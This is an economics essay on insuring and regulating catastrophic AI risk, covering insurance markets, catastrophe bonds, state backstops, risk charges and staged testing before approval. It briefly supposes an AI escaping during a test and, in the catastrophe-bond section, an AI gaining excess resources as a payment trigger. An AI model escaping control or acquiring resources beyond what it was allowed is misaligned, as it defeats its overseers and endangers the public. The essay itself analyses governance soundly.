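A car insurer can base premiums on records of past thefts, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes. Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that every new risk starts this way and that AI is easier to study than nuclear power was. Insurers can cheaply red-team a working AI system, which means attacking it to find faults. They can also check customers' safeguards throughout the year, as cyber insurers have begun to do by scanning computer systems instead of relying on annual questionnaires.

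Tests are most useful for finding faults that an insurer knows how to trigger, and much less useful for estimating the probability of a very rare event. If the catastrophe has a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening each year, an insurer that perfectly simulated 1,000 years of use would still have a 61% chance of never seeing it.

The best precedent for pricing such a risk is again nuclear power. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers were assuming about one serious accident per 400 years of a reactor's operation. A government report had estimated one per 20,000 years. Later accident data showed that the insurers were closer. Part of that accuracy may have been luck, because premiums also include the cost of capital and a charge for uncertainty, so the accident rate inferred from them could be too high.

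An error as large as the difference between those two estimates would make a premium nearly useless for guiding how much care a developer takes. Expected claims on the $700 billion policy are $350 million a year. An insurer would charge $7 million if it underestimated the risk by a factor of 50, and $17.5 billion if it overestimated the risk by the same factor. The amount a developer saved on its premium by halving the risk would also be wrong by a factor of 50.

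Insurers have done worst with dangers they did not think about. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly well with Covid-19, but business-interruption insurers had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, many US insurers included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Afterward, the price per dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

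Each year, the US Treasury writes a detailed scenario of a terrorist attack, and all but the smallest insurers in the market must estimate their losses from it. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe this exercise and propose one like it for AI. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware at about the same time. The Treasury tells insurers exactly where the plane crashes and how soon to assume the cloud service recovers. Insurers calculate how much they would pay and how much the government would pay. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion. Running the whole terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

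Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that AI disasters could be much larger and set off further disasters, which would make them harder to model. More fundamentally, the exercise estimates the loss if a scenario happens, but setting a premium also requires the scenario's probability. Scenarios could still help insurers notice dangers and decide which safeguards to require.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two critics of relying on insurance, doubt that insurers will price AI cover in ways that make developers safer. They point to cyber insurance, where insurers have struggled to measure how risky each customer is. Trout accepts that AI insurers may have to rely on rough measures such as a company's size, its industry and how widely it deploys its models. Cyber insurers have made money using rough measures, although their policies exclude many catastrophes. Premiums based on such measures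 would still discourage developers from deploying AI too widely.

However, rough measures do not meet the condition for efficient care. If the premium depended on the number of users, a developer could lower it by serving fewer people but not by making its model safer. The premium would also not reflect dangers that arise during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

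## Checking whether private insurers can supply the cover

The company behind the example release would need $700 billion of catastrophe cover before its premium gave it enough reason to buy the $200 million safety measure. Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers), sells a policy that covers errors by AI models and pays at most $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. The company would need 14,000 such policies to reach $700 billion of cover.

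### Cover on sale in late 2026

There seems to be enough demand for cover. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Nick Studer, the head of the insurance broker Marsh Risk, says there is too little capacity to cover every risk the AI boom creates, although he thinks this is changing.

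Lewin-Smith sells AI insurance and has a reason to overstate demand, but at least one potential buyer describes the same shortage. In the registration statement for its share offering, Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It adds that it may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all, the National Law Review reports. Companies tend to list many risks in these documents because investors can sue over the ones they leave out, but the warning is consistent with the coverage limits insurers offer.

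Several specialist insurers have entered the market since 2025. Leung and colleagues list Armilla, which started in April 2025 and raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which offers up to $50 million and ties its cover to an audit. Insurers often price such policies by running simulations to see how often a model makes mistakes. An insurer with $50 million at stake has little reason to look for faults that could cost trillions, but its testing can still reassure regulators and investors, even when the policy would pay only a fraction of the possible loss.

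Some of the new policies also cover less than a buyer might expect. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes policies that cover only a listed model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems the policyholder cannot explain. A frontier developer would struggle to get useful cover from a policy with the black-box exclusion, because nobody can fully explain how its models produce their outputs.

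### Silent cover and exclusions

Many AI losses fall under policies that do not mention AI. If an AI-controlled robot injures a visitor to a factory, the factory's general liability policy may pay because it covers injuries to visitors. Insurers call this silent cover. According to Hindustan Times, the insurance broker Aon estimates that silent cover accounts for more than 90% of insured AI risks. Silent cover does nothing to encourage care with AI, because the insurer has not charged for the AI risk.

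Insurers have begun to remove it. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The National Law Review explains what each one removes from a general liability policy:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury, a category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
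- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of the policy that covers products and completed work.

Verisk is considering further exclusions for AI agents. The insurer W. R. Berkley has proposed a much broader exclusion for any claim arising from any use of AI, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

Bloomberg Law reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. That number overstates the loss of cover, because a filing only allows an insurer to use an exclusion. AIG, for example, says it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. Bloomberg Law calls the rollout limited so far and says policyholders should worry more about older exclusions, such as those for cyberattacks or professional services, which can also block AI claims.

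Some of the industry is resisting AI exclusions. In October, Studer wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and Marsh said it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer did so. Other insurers have clarified their cover instead. Coalition and Axa XL, for instance, have added AI terms to their cyber policies. Cyber insurance developed in this way, from silent cover to exclusions and then to separately priced policies.

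Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions to see where the boundary now lies. They found a public position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Insurers expressly covered the threat in 52.7% of these, were silent on it in 27.5% and excluded it in 19.7%. The 52.7% figure is an upper limit because it relies on marketing material, and the actual contracts may be narrower. It is compatible with Aon's 90% because Leung and colleagues count each product once, however much cover insurers sell under it, and more than half of the products on their list are new AI policies or AI additions to existing ones.

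Several insurers cover false statements by chatbots, copyright infringement and model drift, which is the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes. None expressly covers harm from AI tools that employees use without permission. The availability of cover is a poor guide to how often things go wrong. Seven products cover model drift, which matched none of 3,054 documented incidents, while three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

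Nobody on the list sells cover for the total loss when one AI provider's fault hits the customers of many insurers at once.

### One fault, many claims

An insurer with many customers wants the average claim to be predictable. Let σ be the standard deviation of one customer's yearly claims, a measure of how widely they vary, and let ρ be the correlation between any two customers' claims. With n similar customers, the standard deviation of the average claim is

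σ · √((1 − ρ)/n + ρ).

If claims are independent, ρ is zero and the expression becomes σ/√n, which shrinks toward zero as the insurer adds customers. If ρ is positive, the expression never falls below σ·√ρ, however many customers the insurer has.

| Number of customers | Variation of the average claim, no correlation | Variation of the average claim, correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% of σ | 100% of σ |
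| 100 | 10% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 32% |

Suppose 10,000 businesses each buy $1 million of cover against a 1% yearly chance that their AI fails. If the failures are independent, the insurer expects $100 million in claims a year and needs less than $30 million of capital on top of the premiums to pay all claims in 99.5% of years. If all the businesses use one model that fails for everyone or for no one, the insurer has to pay $10 billion in one year out of 100. To meet the same 99.5% standard, it needs $9.9 billion of capital, more than 300 times as much.

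Customers can reduce this problem by using different models. If they were split evenly among three models with independent faults, one fault would cost $3.3 billion, and about $3.2 billion of capital would meet the same standard. The benefit would disappear if the three models shared a weakness, such as vulnerability to the same form of attack.

Reinsurers already handle correlated losses from hurricanes. They can balance storms in Florida against earthquakes in Japan, and they use measured wind speeds to help estimate the damage. But a faulty AI model can fail everywhere it is used at once, and Leung and colleagues see no obvious scale for measuring the severity of such a failure. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said that the industry could handle a single $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's error.

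The catastrophe in the example release is even harder to pool, because there is only one policy. An insurer that charged a premium equal to the expected claims of $350 million a year would take 2,000 years to collect $700 billion, but it would need that capital from the first day.

Reinsurers' shareholders require a return of about 8% to 10% a year, according to Risk & Insurance's *Reinsurance Buyers Gain Pricing Power as Global Capital Hits Record $790 Billion*. The industry's investments have recently returned about 4%, so premiums would have to supply the other 4% to 6%. On $700 billion, that is $28 billion to $42 billion a year.

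Aon estimates that the world's reinsurers had $800 billion of capital in mid-2026, including $144.5 billion from outside investors (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026, *Record $800bn reinsurance capital offers insurers growth opportunities heading into 1.1*). The policy would put seven eighths of this record sum at risk, although the same money already backs cover for storms, earthquakes and other disasters. Reinsurers can use one pool of capital to back several risks that rarely strike together, but not if a single loss could use up most of it. Covering the whole catastrophe would take $1.9 trillion, more than twice the industry's capital.

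These limits could rise. Investors worldwide own well over $100 trillion of shares and bonds, and could provide $700 billion if the return were high enough. Catastrophe bonds are one way to raise this money.

### How catastrophe bonds work

Suppose an insurer wants $200 million of protection against hurricanes for three years. It sets up a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, which sells $200 million of bonds to investors. The vehicle keeps their money in safe assets as collateral. Each year, the investors receive a coupon, which is the interest on the collateral plus a payment from the insurer called the spread. If a hurricane meets the conditions in the contract, known as the trigger, the insurer receives some or all of the collateral and the investors lose that money. Otherwise, the investors get all their money back after three years.

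Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) found that 81% of the amount issued in the second quarter was in bonds that pay according to the insurer's own losses. Another 15% was in bonds that pay according to total losses across the insurance industry. Only 3% was in bonds with a parametric trigger, which depends on a measurement such as wind speed. These bonds can pay quickly, but the payment may not match the damage.

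Investors in a catastrophe bond put up the collateral in advance, so the cover doesn't depend on a thinly capitalised insurer surviving the claim. But every dollar of cover ties up a dollar of investors' money. Brad Adderley, a lawyer who works on these bonds, says in Mondaq's *Commingling Of Risks* that traditional reinsurers can take on more risk because they use leverage, promising more cover than they hold in capital. He doubts that bond investors and similar funds could provide all the insurance needed even for new data centres.

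Investors had $67.6 billion in catastrophe bonds in late November 2026, according to Artemis. Covering the example release would take more than ten times that amount. Almost all existing catastrophe bonds cover natural disasters. The nearest precedent for AI is cyber risk. The insurer Beazley was seeking at least $200 million through its fifth series of cyber catastrophe bonds (Evans, 2026, *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond*).

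### Bonds for AI disasters

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers issue catastrophe bonds themselves. The trigger for payment is the hardest part to design. If it were court-awarded damages, payouts would match a developer's actual losses, but victims and investors might wait years for a verdict. A measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would bring faster payment but might not reliably show whether a catastrophe had occurred. The article suggests combining the two, so that such an event moves the money into escrow and a court ruling releases it.

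According to Leung and colleagues, there are no AI catastrophe bonds because there is no accepted trigger for payment. An outage or the withdrawal of a model is easy to observe, but may have little to do with insurers' losses. Leung and colleagues expect developers and their customers to try contracts, mutual insurance and reinsurance pools before catastrophe bonds.

In the AI Frontiers proposal, each developer's payment would depend partly on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of its safety practices. The article assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want four to six times that amount on top of compensation for the loss, so developers would pay 10% to 14% of the cover each year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the total of $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. The article suggests that the cover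 could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

At the initial size, the reward for safety would be small. A developer with $100 million of cover would save $4 million a year if it improved its score enough to pay 10% instead of 14%, while the monitoring in the example release costs $30 million.

One of the main attractions of hurricane bonds is that hurricanes have little effect on share prices. AI bonds would also lack this advantage, because a large AI disaster would probably send AI shares down just as the bondholders lost their money. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. Someone else would have to take the other side of those bets, though, so investors as a group would remain exposed.

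The article argues that if the bonds failed to sell, that would suggest the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But the bonds could equally fail to sell because investors distrusted the trigger or already owned too many AI shares.

### The price of $700 billion of cover

At a spread of 3%, the cover for the example release would cost $21 billion a year, or 60 times the expected claims of $350 million. Bonds issued in the second quarter of 2026 paid an average spread of 6.63%, according to Artemis. Of that spread, 2.89 percentage points covered expected losses and the other 3.74 were the investors' margin.

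The catastrophe is much less likely than the events behind most of these bonds, so the fairest comparison is the average margin plus the catastrophe's expected loss of 0.05%, for a total of 3.79%.

| Basis for the price | Spread | Yearly cost | Cost divided by expected claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest spread on any bond that quarter | 1.95% | $13.7 billion | 39 |
| Round assumption | 3% | $21 billion | 60 |
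| Expected loss plus average margin | 3.79% | $26.5 billion | 76 |
| Average spread | 6.63% | $46.4 billion | 133 |

Even the lowest spread is about three times what the company could afford from its $5 billion profit.

The average spread was 2.29 times expected losses, but investors demand a higher multiple for very rare risks because, like insurers, they charge for capital and for uncertainty about the odds. The safest bond that quarter had an expected loss of 0.13%, and no bond paid less than 1.95%, so its buyers received at least 15 times their expected loss. Applying the average multiple to the catastrophe therefore gives too low a price, $0.8 billion, which is far below the previous estimate.

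All these spreads come from deals that averaged $236 million. A bond issue ten times the size of the existing market would probably have to pay a higher spread, especially for an unfamiliar risk.

The price also depends on events unrelated to AI. Catastrophe-bond spreads rose after Hurricane Ian struck Florida in 2022, reaching about 11% in early 2023, then fell to about 5.2% by February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Catastrophe-Bond Risk Premia Drop to Rates Last Seen in 2022*. They were still falling in November, apart from a small rise at the end of the month (Evans 2026, *Cat bond risk spreads fall further in November*). At 11%, the cover would cost $77 billion a year, so one bad hurricane could double a developer's premium even if its models became no more dangerous.

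### The effect on care and on releases

A high margin does not necessarily distort a developer's choice of precautions. If m is the margin and C the amount of cover, the yearly cost is

p(x)·C + m·C,

where p(x) is again the chance of the loss at a given level of care. Extra care changes only the first term, so the $200 million measure would save the company as much as it would with a premium equal to expected claims.

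The decision to release the model is different, because at bond-market prices the company would pay $26.5 billion for cover, 76 times the expected claims of $0.35 billion. Some extra charge is reasonable, but risk aversion raised the planner's figure for the catastrophe by only about 10%, or roughly doubled it when the loss fell on a fifth of Americans.

Requiring this cover would therefore stop many releases whose benefits far exceed their harm, including a version of the example release with no extinction risk.

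The price of cover gives the company the right incentive to take care only if the margin stays the same when the risk falls. If investors charged 76 times expected claims at every level of risk, a measure that halved the chance of the catastrophe would save the company about $13 billion a year on its cover but prevent only $500 million of expected harm. The company would therefore spend far too much on precautions. If investors refused to accept less than 1.95% for any bond, the same measure would save nothing on the cover, and the company would not pay for the measure.

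Even with a constant margin, the company would gain too much from precautions that limit the damage. If it could cut the possible loss from $2 trillion to $200 billion, it would need only $100 billion of cover on top of its own assets. It would save $22.7 billion a year by preventing $0.9 billion of expected harm.

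## Using state cover, charges or limits instead

At bond-market prices, $700 billion of catastrophe cover would cost the company behind the example release about $26.5 billion a year, although expected claims are only $350 million. Much of the difference pays investors for keeping the money ready. A government can promise to pay without setting money aside, because it can tax or borrow after the loss. It can also charge for a risk without insuring it, or forbid a release.

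### Nuclear power and terrorism

The United States has backed cover for nuclear accidents since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Plant owners take on all liability for harm to the public, and after a severe release of radiation they give up most of their legal defences. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of funding for that liability. Private insurers cover the first $500 million at each site. If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total. A 5% surcharge on the owners' payments can bring the total from both layers to about $16.3 billion.

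The industry's liability stops there. Congress would decide whether to pay for any further damage, and the Act does not specify a source of funding. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The cap for a similar US accident, involving three reactors, would be $47.8 billion. No US accident has yet gone beyond the first layer, and Three Mile Island cost insurers about $71 million.

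The owner of a single-reactor site pays an average of $1.1 million a year for the $500 million policy, or 0.22% of the cover, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Owners buy no insurance for damage above the cap, so the cap is a subsidy, but nobody knows how large it is. *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price‐Anderson Liability Limit* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1990) puts it at $60 million per reactor a year before 1982 and about $22 million under the higher cap that Congress set in 1988.

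Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes later corrected an error in that work, and the correction cut the estimates to about a tenth of their original size. Writing in Regulation (2002), Heyes called both sets of results, including his own, unreliable because they assume that someone at the insurance company knows the true odds. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated only $600,000 per reactor a year. Its published inputs do not support even that figure, since a $500 billion accident that happens three times in 100 million years costs an average of $15,000 a year.

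Congress created the US terrorism insurance programme in 2002, after insurers and reinsurers had abandoned the market, according to ABA Banking Journal's *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). After a certified attack, each insurer first pays its losses up to 20% of its yearly premiums in the covered lines. The government then pays 80% of the rest, until total losses reach $100 billion, and can recover some of the money through later surcharges on policyholders. Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection, and no industry pool pays before the government does.

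The programme has never had a claim, according to Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism* (2026). It expires in 2027. Both chambers of Congress have voted to extend it by seven years, but their bills set different thresholds (Rosanes 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

### When a state can carry risk cheaply

In 1970, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind proved a theorem that explains much of the appeal of state cover. Suppose a government divides a risky loss equally among n taxpayers, and the loss is unrelated to the rest of their income. Let σ be the standard deviation of the total loss, c each person's consumption and γ their risk aversion. Beyond their share of the expected loss, each person would pay about γσ²/(2cn²) to avoid the risk. For all n people together, the extra cost is

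γσ²/(2cn),

which shrinks toward zero as the number of taxpayers grows.

Suppose that one million people, who each consume $40,000 a year and have a risk aversion of 2, shared the cost of the $20 billion accident in the example release. Each would face a 1 in 200 chance of losing $20,000 and would pay about $199 a year to avoid it, about twice the expected loss of $100. If all 340 million Americans shared the cost instead, each would lose about $59 in an accident. Bearing the risk would then cost the whole country about $150,000 a year on top of expected claims of $100 million.

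The theorem fails for a loss that hits every taxpayer. If a catastrophe cut everyone's consumption by a quarter, a dollar of tax would hurt about 1.8 times as much as in a normal year (0.75⁻²). Spreading the bill over more people would not help because they would have losses too, and after extinction there would be no taxpayers.

State cover is still useful for a catastrophe that hits some people harder than others. The $2 trillion loss costs the equivalent of $2.1 billion a year if it falls on a fifth of Americans, but $1.1 billion if everyone shares it. The state could save the equivalent of about $1 billion a year by taxing everyone to compensate the victims.

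The state could also sell cover for far less than the bond market charges. If it charged only expected claims, $1.9 trillion of cover would cost the company $950 million a year, which it could pay out of its $5 billion profit. A version of the release with no extinction risk could then go ahead, as it should, whereas bond-market prices would stop it. But some of the bond market's margin reflects a real cost of bearing risk, which a state guarantee only moves to taxpayers.

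### How cheap cover encourages risk

State cover for a fixed fee creates the same moral hazard as private insurance at a fixed premium, because better monitoring no longer saves the company money. If the fee equalled the $150 million a year that the company expects to pay in damages, the company would at least count that cost when deciding whether to release the model.

If the cover were free, the company would also ignore the $150 million when deciding whether to release the model. A model that earned $50 million a year and did $150 million of insured harm would become profitable.

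A cap on liability can have a similar effect. Suppose an AI version of Price-Anderson required $500 million of private insurance and a $20 billion pool, shared equally by five developers, with no liability above that. The accident would cost the company $4.4 billion instead of $20 billion, and the catastrophe would cost it $4.5 billion instead of $100 billion. The company's expected payments would fall from $150 million a year to about $24 million. Even if its insurance premium fully reflected its care, the monitoring would save it only $11 million.

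The other four developers would save $39 million between them if the company bought the monitoring, so they would have good reason to insist on it. Nuclear operators, who share losses in this way, do put pressure on one another. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how their inspection body once got a utility's chief executive dismissed by sending the board warnings that the utility had ignored.

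A backstop that began only above the company's own $100 billion would not make the company less careful, because it could never have paid for losses above that amount. There is little evidence on whether the nuclear cap has made plants less safe. Heyes points out that even with the cap, an operator would lose a great deal in a serious accident, including the plant, and that regulators limit its chances to cut corners.

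### Proposals for an AI backstop

Trout's paper on the nuclear precedent proposes making frontier developers strictly liable for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Nobody else would be liable, which would reduce litigation and let insurers commit more money to each developer. The law would cap liability well above what a developer could pay and require insurance up to the cap.

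Compulsory insurance could correct for developers' overconfidence. The developers who move fastest may be those who most underestimate the danger, and they would have to pay the premium even if they thought a disaster would never happen.

Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would reduce AI development without making developers more careful. With a $200 billion cap and full insurance, the company behind the example release would take into account $100 million a year for the accident and $100 million a year for the catastrophe. Together, these are 0.6% of the total harm, compared with 0.4% under ordinary strict liability.

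The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes a federal backstop in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). The government would first build a database of AI incidents so that Congress could roughly estimate the losses it would cover. Private insurers would pay roughly the first $500 million of a catastrophe, an industry pool would pay the next tens of billions, and the government would cover losses beyond that. CSIS prefers this structure to the terrorism programme, which Trout and colleagues describe as a subsidy that has encouraged carelessness.

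CSIS wants the law to define in advance which model failures count, how large the combined losses must be, and who decides. Without clear definitions, victims could wait years for payment. After a 2017 cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought until January 2024 over $1.4 billion of losses, because the insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied.

CSIS argues that if private insurers prove able to cover AI, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. Heyes rejected a similar argument about nuclear power. If a government pays for someone's car insurance, that person receives a subsidy whether or not the car crashes. A backstop can also change how developers behave long before anyone makes a claim.

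A government can demand safety measures or payments in exchange for a backstop. Trout and colleagues report that Price-Anderson has earned the US government a modest profit. Leung and colleagues think that, of the options, a state backstop has the greatest capacity to cover extreme losses but the least political support in the near term, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments to act.

### Charging for a loss that the state would never pay

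A private insurer would charge nothing for extinction risk, but a state can charge developers by law. A Pigouvian tax is a tax equal to the harm that an activity does to others. It is meant to change what people do, so it does not have to match any later payment to victims.

Strict liability makes the company count $0.15 billion of the $35.1 billion in yearly harm, so the charge would have to cover the remaining $34.95 billion. That is seven times the company's profit and about 70% of OpenAI's annualised revenue, which Fortune reported in December 2026 as about $50 billion. The company would cancel the release. If it found a precaution that halved the extinction risk, the charge would fall by $17 billion.

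The charge would also stop the medical model that is worth $40 billion a year to patients but earns its developer little, even though its benefits exceed its harm by $4.9 billion. To avoid this, the state would have to pay the developer for some of the benefits to patients.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposes compulsory state cover that would act as a charge of this kind. Developers would pay a fee for each training run above a certain size. A government agency would estimate how bad each type of disaster would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate the probabilities in a yearly survey.

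The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays people more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. If respondents expected 10% of the group to put a risk above 1 in 10,000 and 20% did so, that answer would earn a bonus. Each person then does best by answering honestly, as long as they expect most others to be honest. Developers would still have a reason to understate their own risks, so the agency could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

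Trout would use the fees to top up developers' spending on safety research, with a formula that rewards research that helps the whole industry. The formula takes the square root of each developer's contribution to a project, adds the roots and squares the sum to get the project's total funding. If five developers gave $1 million each, the project would get $25 million, while a project with a single $5 million contribution would get nothing extra.

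The scheme has two weaknesses. The survey rewards experts for giving honest opinions, but they may all be wrong. Trout also recommends basing the fee on computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. A fee based on this alone would have the flaw Trout finds in the old nuclear indemnity fees, which were proportional to a plant's maximum power and so rewarded operators only for building smaller plants.

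An error in the probability changes the charge almost in proportion:

| Regulator's estimate of the yearly extinction risk | Yearly charge | Saving if the company halves the extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $4.35 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $34.95 billion | $17 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $340.95 billion | $170 billion |

Suppose the true risk is 1 in 100,000. With the lowest charge, the company would keep about $0.5 billion of its profit and go ahead, and society would lose $15.1 billion a year. With the highest charge, a developer would cancel even a release worth $300 billion a year, or spend up to $170 billion on a precaution worth $17 billion. Errors of this size are plausible, since insurers' and the US government's estimates of the odds of a nuclear accident once differed by a factor of 50.

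### Testing before approval

Another weakness of liability is that it relies on the developer's own view of the danger. A developer that thinks a disaster is almost impossible will not worry about damages, even if it could pay them in full.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) build a model around this disagreement. A developer can release an AI to everyone at once or test it first on a limited number of users. The test may reveal how harmful the AI is, but it also does harm in proportion to the number of users. Developers are at least as optimistic as the rest of society, and the regulator cannot tell how optimistic each one is.

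For example, suppose an AI is worth $20 billion a year to its 10 million potential users, and the developer can charge them that full amount. Society sees a 50% chance that the AI is dangerous, in which case general use would do $400 billion of harm a year. The expected harm is $200 billion a year, so a planner would not release it untested. The developer puts the chance at 2%, so it expects to pay $8 billion a year in damages and releases the AI. Taxes on actual harm would give the best outcome only if the developer agreed with society about the odds.

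The regulator could instead tax the expected harm, using its own estimate. The developer would owe $200 billion for a general release and would decide to test first, but it would choose too large a test. Suppose the chance that the test reveals the truth rises with the square root of the number of testers and reaches 100% at K testers. If N people would use the AI in all, the best number of testers is

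(½ · Λ · N/K)² · K,

where Λ is the expected gain from being able to release a safe AI next year, divided by the net harm of releasing it to everyone untested this year.

Let K be 1 million, and count both years equally. Society puts the chance that the AI is safe and worth $20 billion at 50%, so the expected gain is $10 billion. The net harm of an untested release is $200 billion − $20 billion = $180 billion. Λ is therefore 10/180, and the best test has about 77,000 users. The tax makes the developer face the same $180 billion cost, but the developer is 98% sure that the AI is safe and expects to gain $19.6 billion. It would therefore test the AI on about 296,000 people.

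A higher tax on testing could correct this, but the right amount depends on the developer's private belief, and developers could pay less tax by pretending to be more worried than they are. If the regulator set one tax rate for all developers, some tests would be too large and others too small.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator can reach the planner's optimum by limiting the number of users in two stages. In the example, the regulator would let the developer test the AI on at most 77,000 people, then use the results to approve a general release or order its withdrawal. An optimistic developer will always want at least 77,000 testers, so the regulator does not need to know how optimistic the developer is. The rule also works if the developer cannot pay a tax larger than its revenue. A tax that took all the revenue of any developer that exceeded the limit would have the same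 effect.

Some real policies resemble this rule. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks before a wider release. The European Union's AI Act provides for supervised testing before full deployment, while the United States has relied more on liability after harm occurs.

The model is less reassuring for the most extreme risks. If a release cannot be reversed, a trial release has no value in the model, and the regulator should forbid any AI whose expected harm exceeds its benefits. A developer that publishes its AI for anyone to download cannot take it back. An AI that escapes during a test may do as much harm as a released one, however few people took part. A trial with 77,000 users would also be very unlikely to reveal a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of extinction unless the regulator knew which warning signs to look for. The rule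 also depends on the regulator's beliefs, so an overly pessimistic regulator would block useful AI.

The earlier version of the paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), recommends combining compulsory testing with liability, without requiring approval before release. Its model assumes that everyone agrees about the odds, but the developer also chooses how novel its AI is, and more novel AI carries more uncertain risks. With approval alone, developers still create AI that is too risky. Liability alone would be enough if developers could always pay the damages, but they cannot.

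Testing makes this inability to pay less important. Suppose a test shows that an AI would certainly do $400 billion of harm. A developer with $100 billion in assets could pay only a quarter of the damages, but it still would not lose those assets to earn $20 billion. When testing is cheap, the combination therefore comes close to the best outcome. But it depends on the developer accepting the result, which is harder to assume if developers and society disagree as they do in the 2026 version.

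### Choosing between charges, limits and liability

Martin Weitzman compared charges with limits in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). Suppose a regulator does not know exactly how much safety will cost a company. With a charge on risk, the company chooses how much safety to buy, and it buys less if safety turns out to be expensive. With a limit, it has to reach a fixed level of safety whatever the cost. The expected advantage of a charge over a limit is

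s²(C − B)/(2C²),

where s is the typical error in the regulator's estimate of the cost of one more unit of safety, C is how steeply that cost rises as the company buys more safety, and B is how steeply the benefit of another unit falls.

Suppose s is $10 million and C is $1 million. If B is $3 million, a limit is better than a charge by $100 million, because even a small shortfall in safety does a lot of damage. If B is zero, a charge is better by $50 million.

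Extinction risk fits the second case when measured as a probability, because each additional 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction costs Americans $34 billion, whether the initial risk was low or high. But a regulator can only measure things like computing power and test scores. If the danger rises abruptly once models pass a certain level of ability, a small error in the charge could lead a company past that level, so a limit would be safer.

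*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability with safety rules. Liability is better when companies know more than regulators about the risks and the cost of reducing them. It is also cheaper to run, because courts act only after harm occurs. Rules are better when companies could not pay for the harm or might escape a lawsuit. AI developers probably know more than regulators about their own models, but they could not pay for a catastrophe, and nobody could sue them after human extinction.

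Shavell concluded that it is often best to use both regulation and liability. Regulators can set a minimum standard that is less strict than the ideal, to avoid imposing excessive costs on companies for which precautions do little good. Liability then gives companies that can pay damages a reason to do more. For the example release, that would mean using liability for the accident and limits or charges for the two larger losses.

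Prize-sharing and having fewer developers could weaken the race, and both could be combined with any of these instruments. The table compares how the instruments would work for each class of loss in the example release.

| Instrument | Insurable accident | Survivable catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Company counts the full $100 million a year | Company counts $50 million of $1 billion a year | Company pays nothing |
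| Compulsory private insurance | Adds cost but little deterrence | Could reward care, but the market cannot supply enough cover | Premium is zero |
| Free or flat-priced state cover | Makes the company less careful | Compensates victims but does not reward care | Pays nothing |
| State cover priced by risk | Unnecessary, because the company can pay | Rewards care and costs less than private cover, if the state can estimate the risk | Fee can deter, but cover pays nothing |
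| State charge without cover | Unnecessary if liability works | $0.95 billion a year, on top of liability | $34 billion a year, but a tenfold error in the risk changes it tenfold |
| Testing and approval | Can find common faults before release | Works if a limited test can reveal the danger | Works only if testing is itself safe and can detect the danger; otherwise the regulator must decide without a test |
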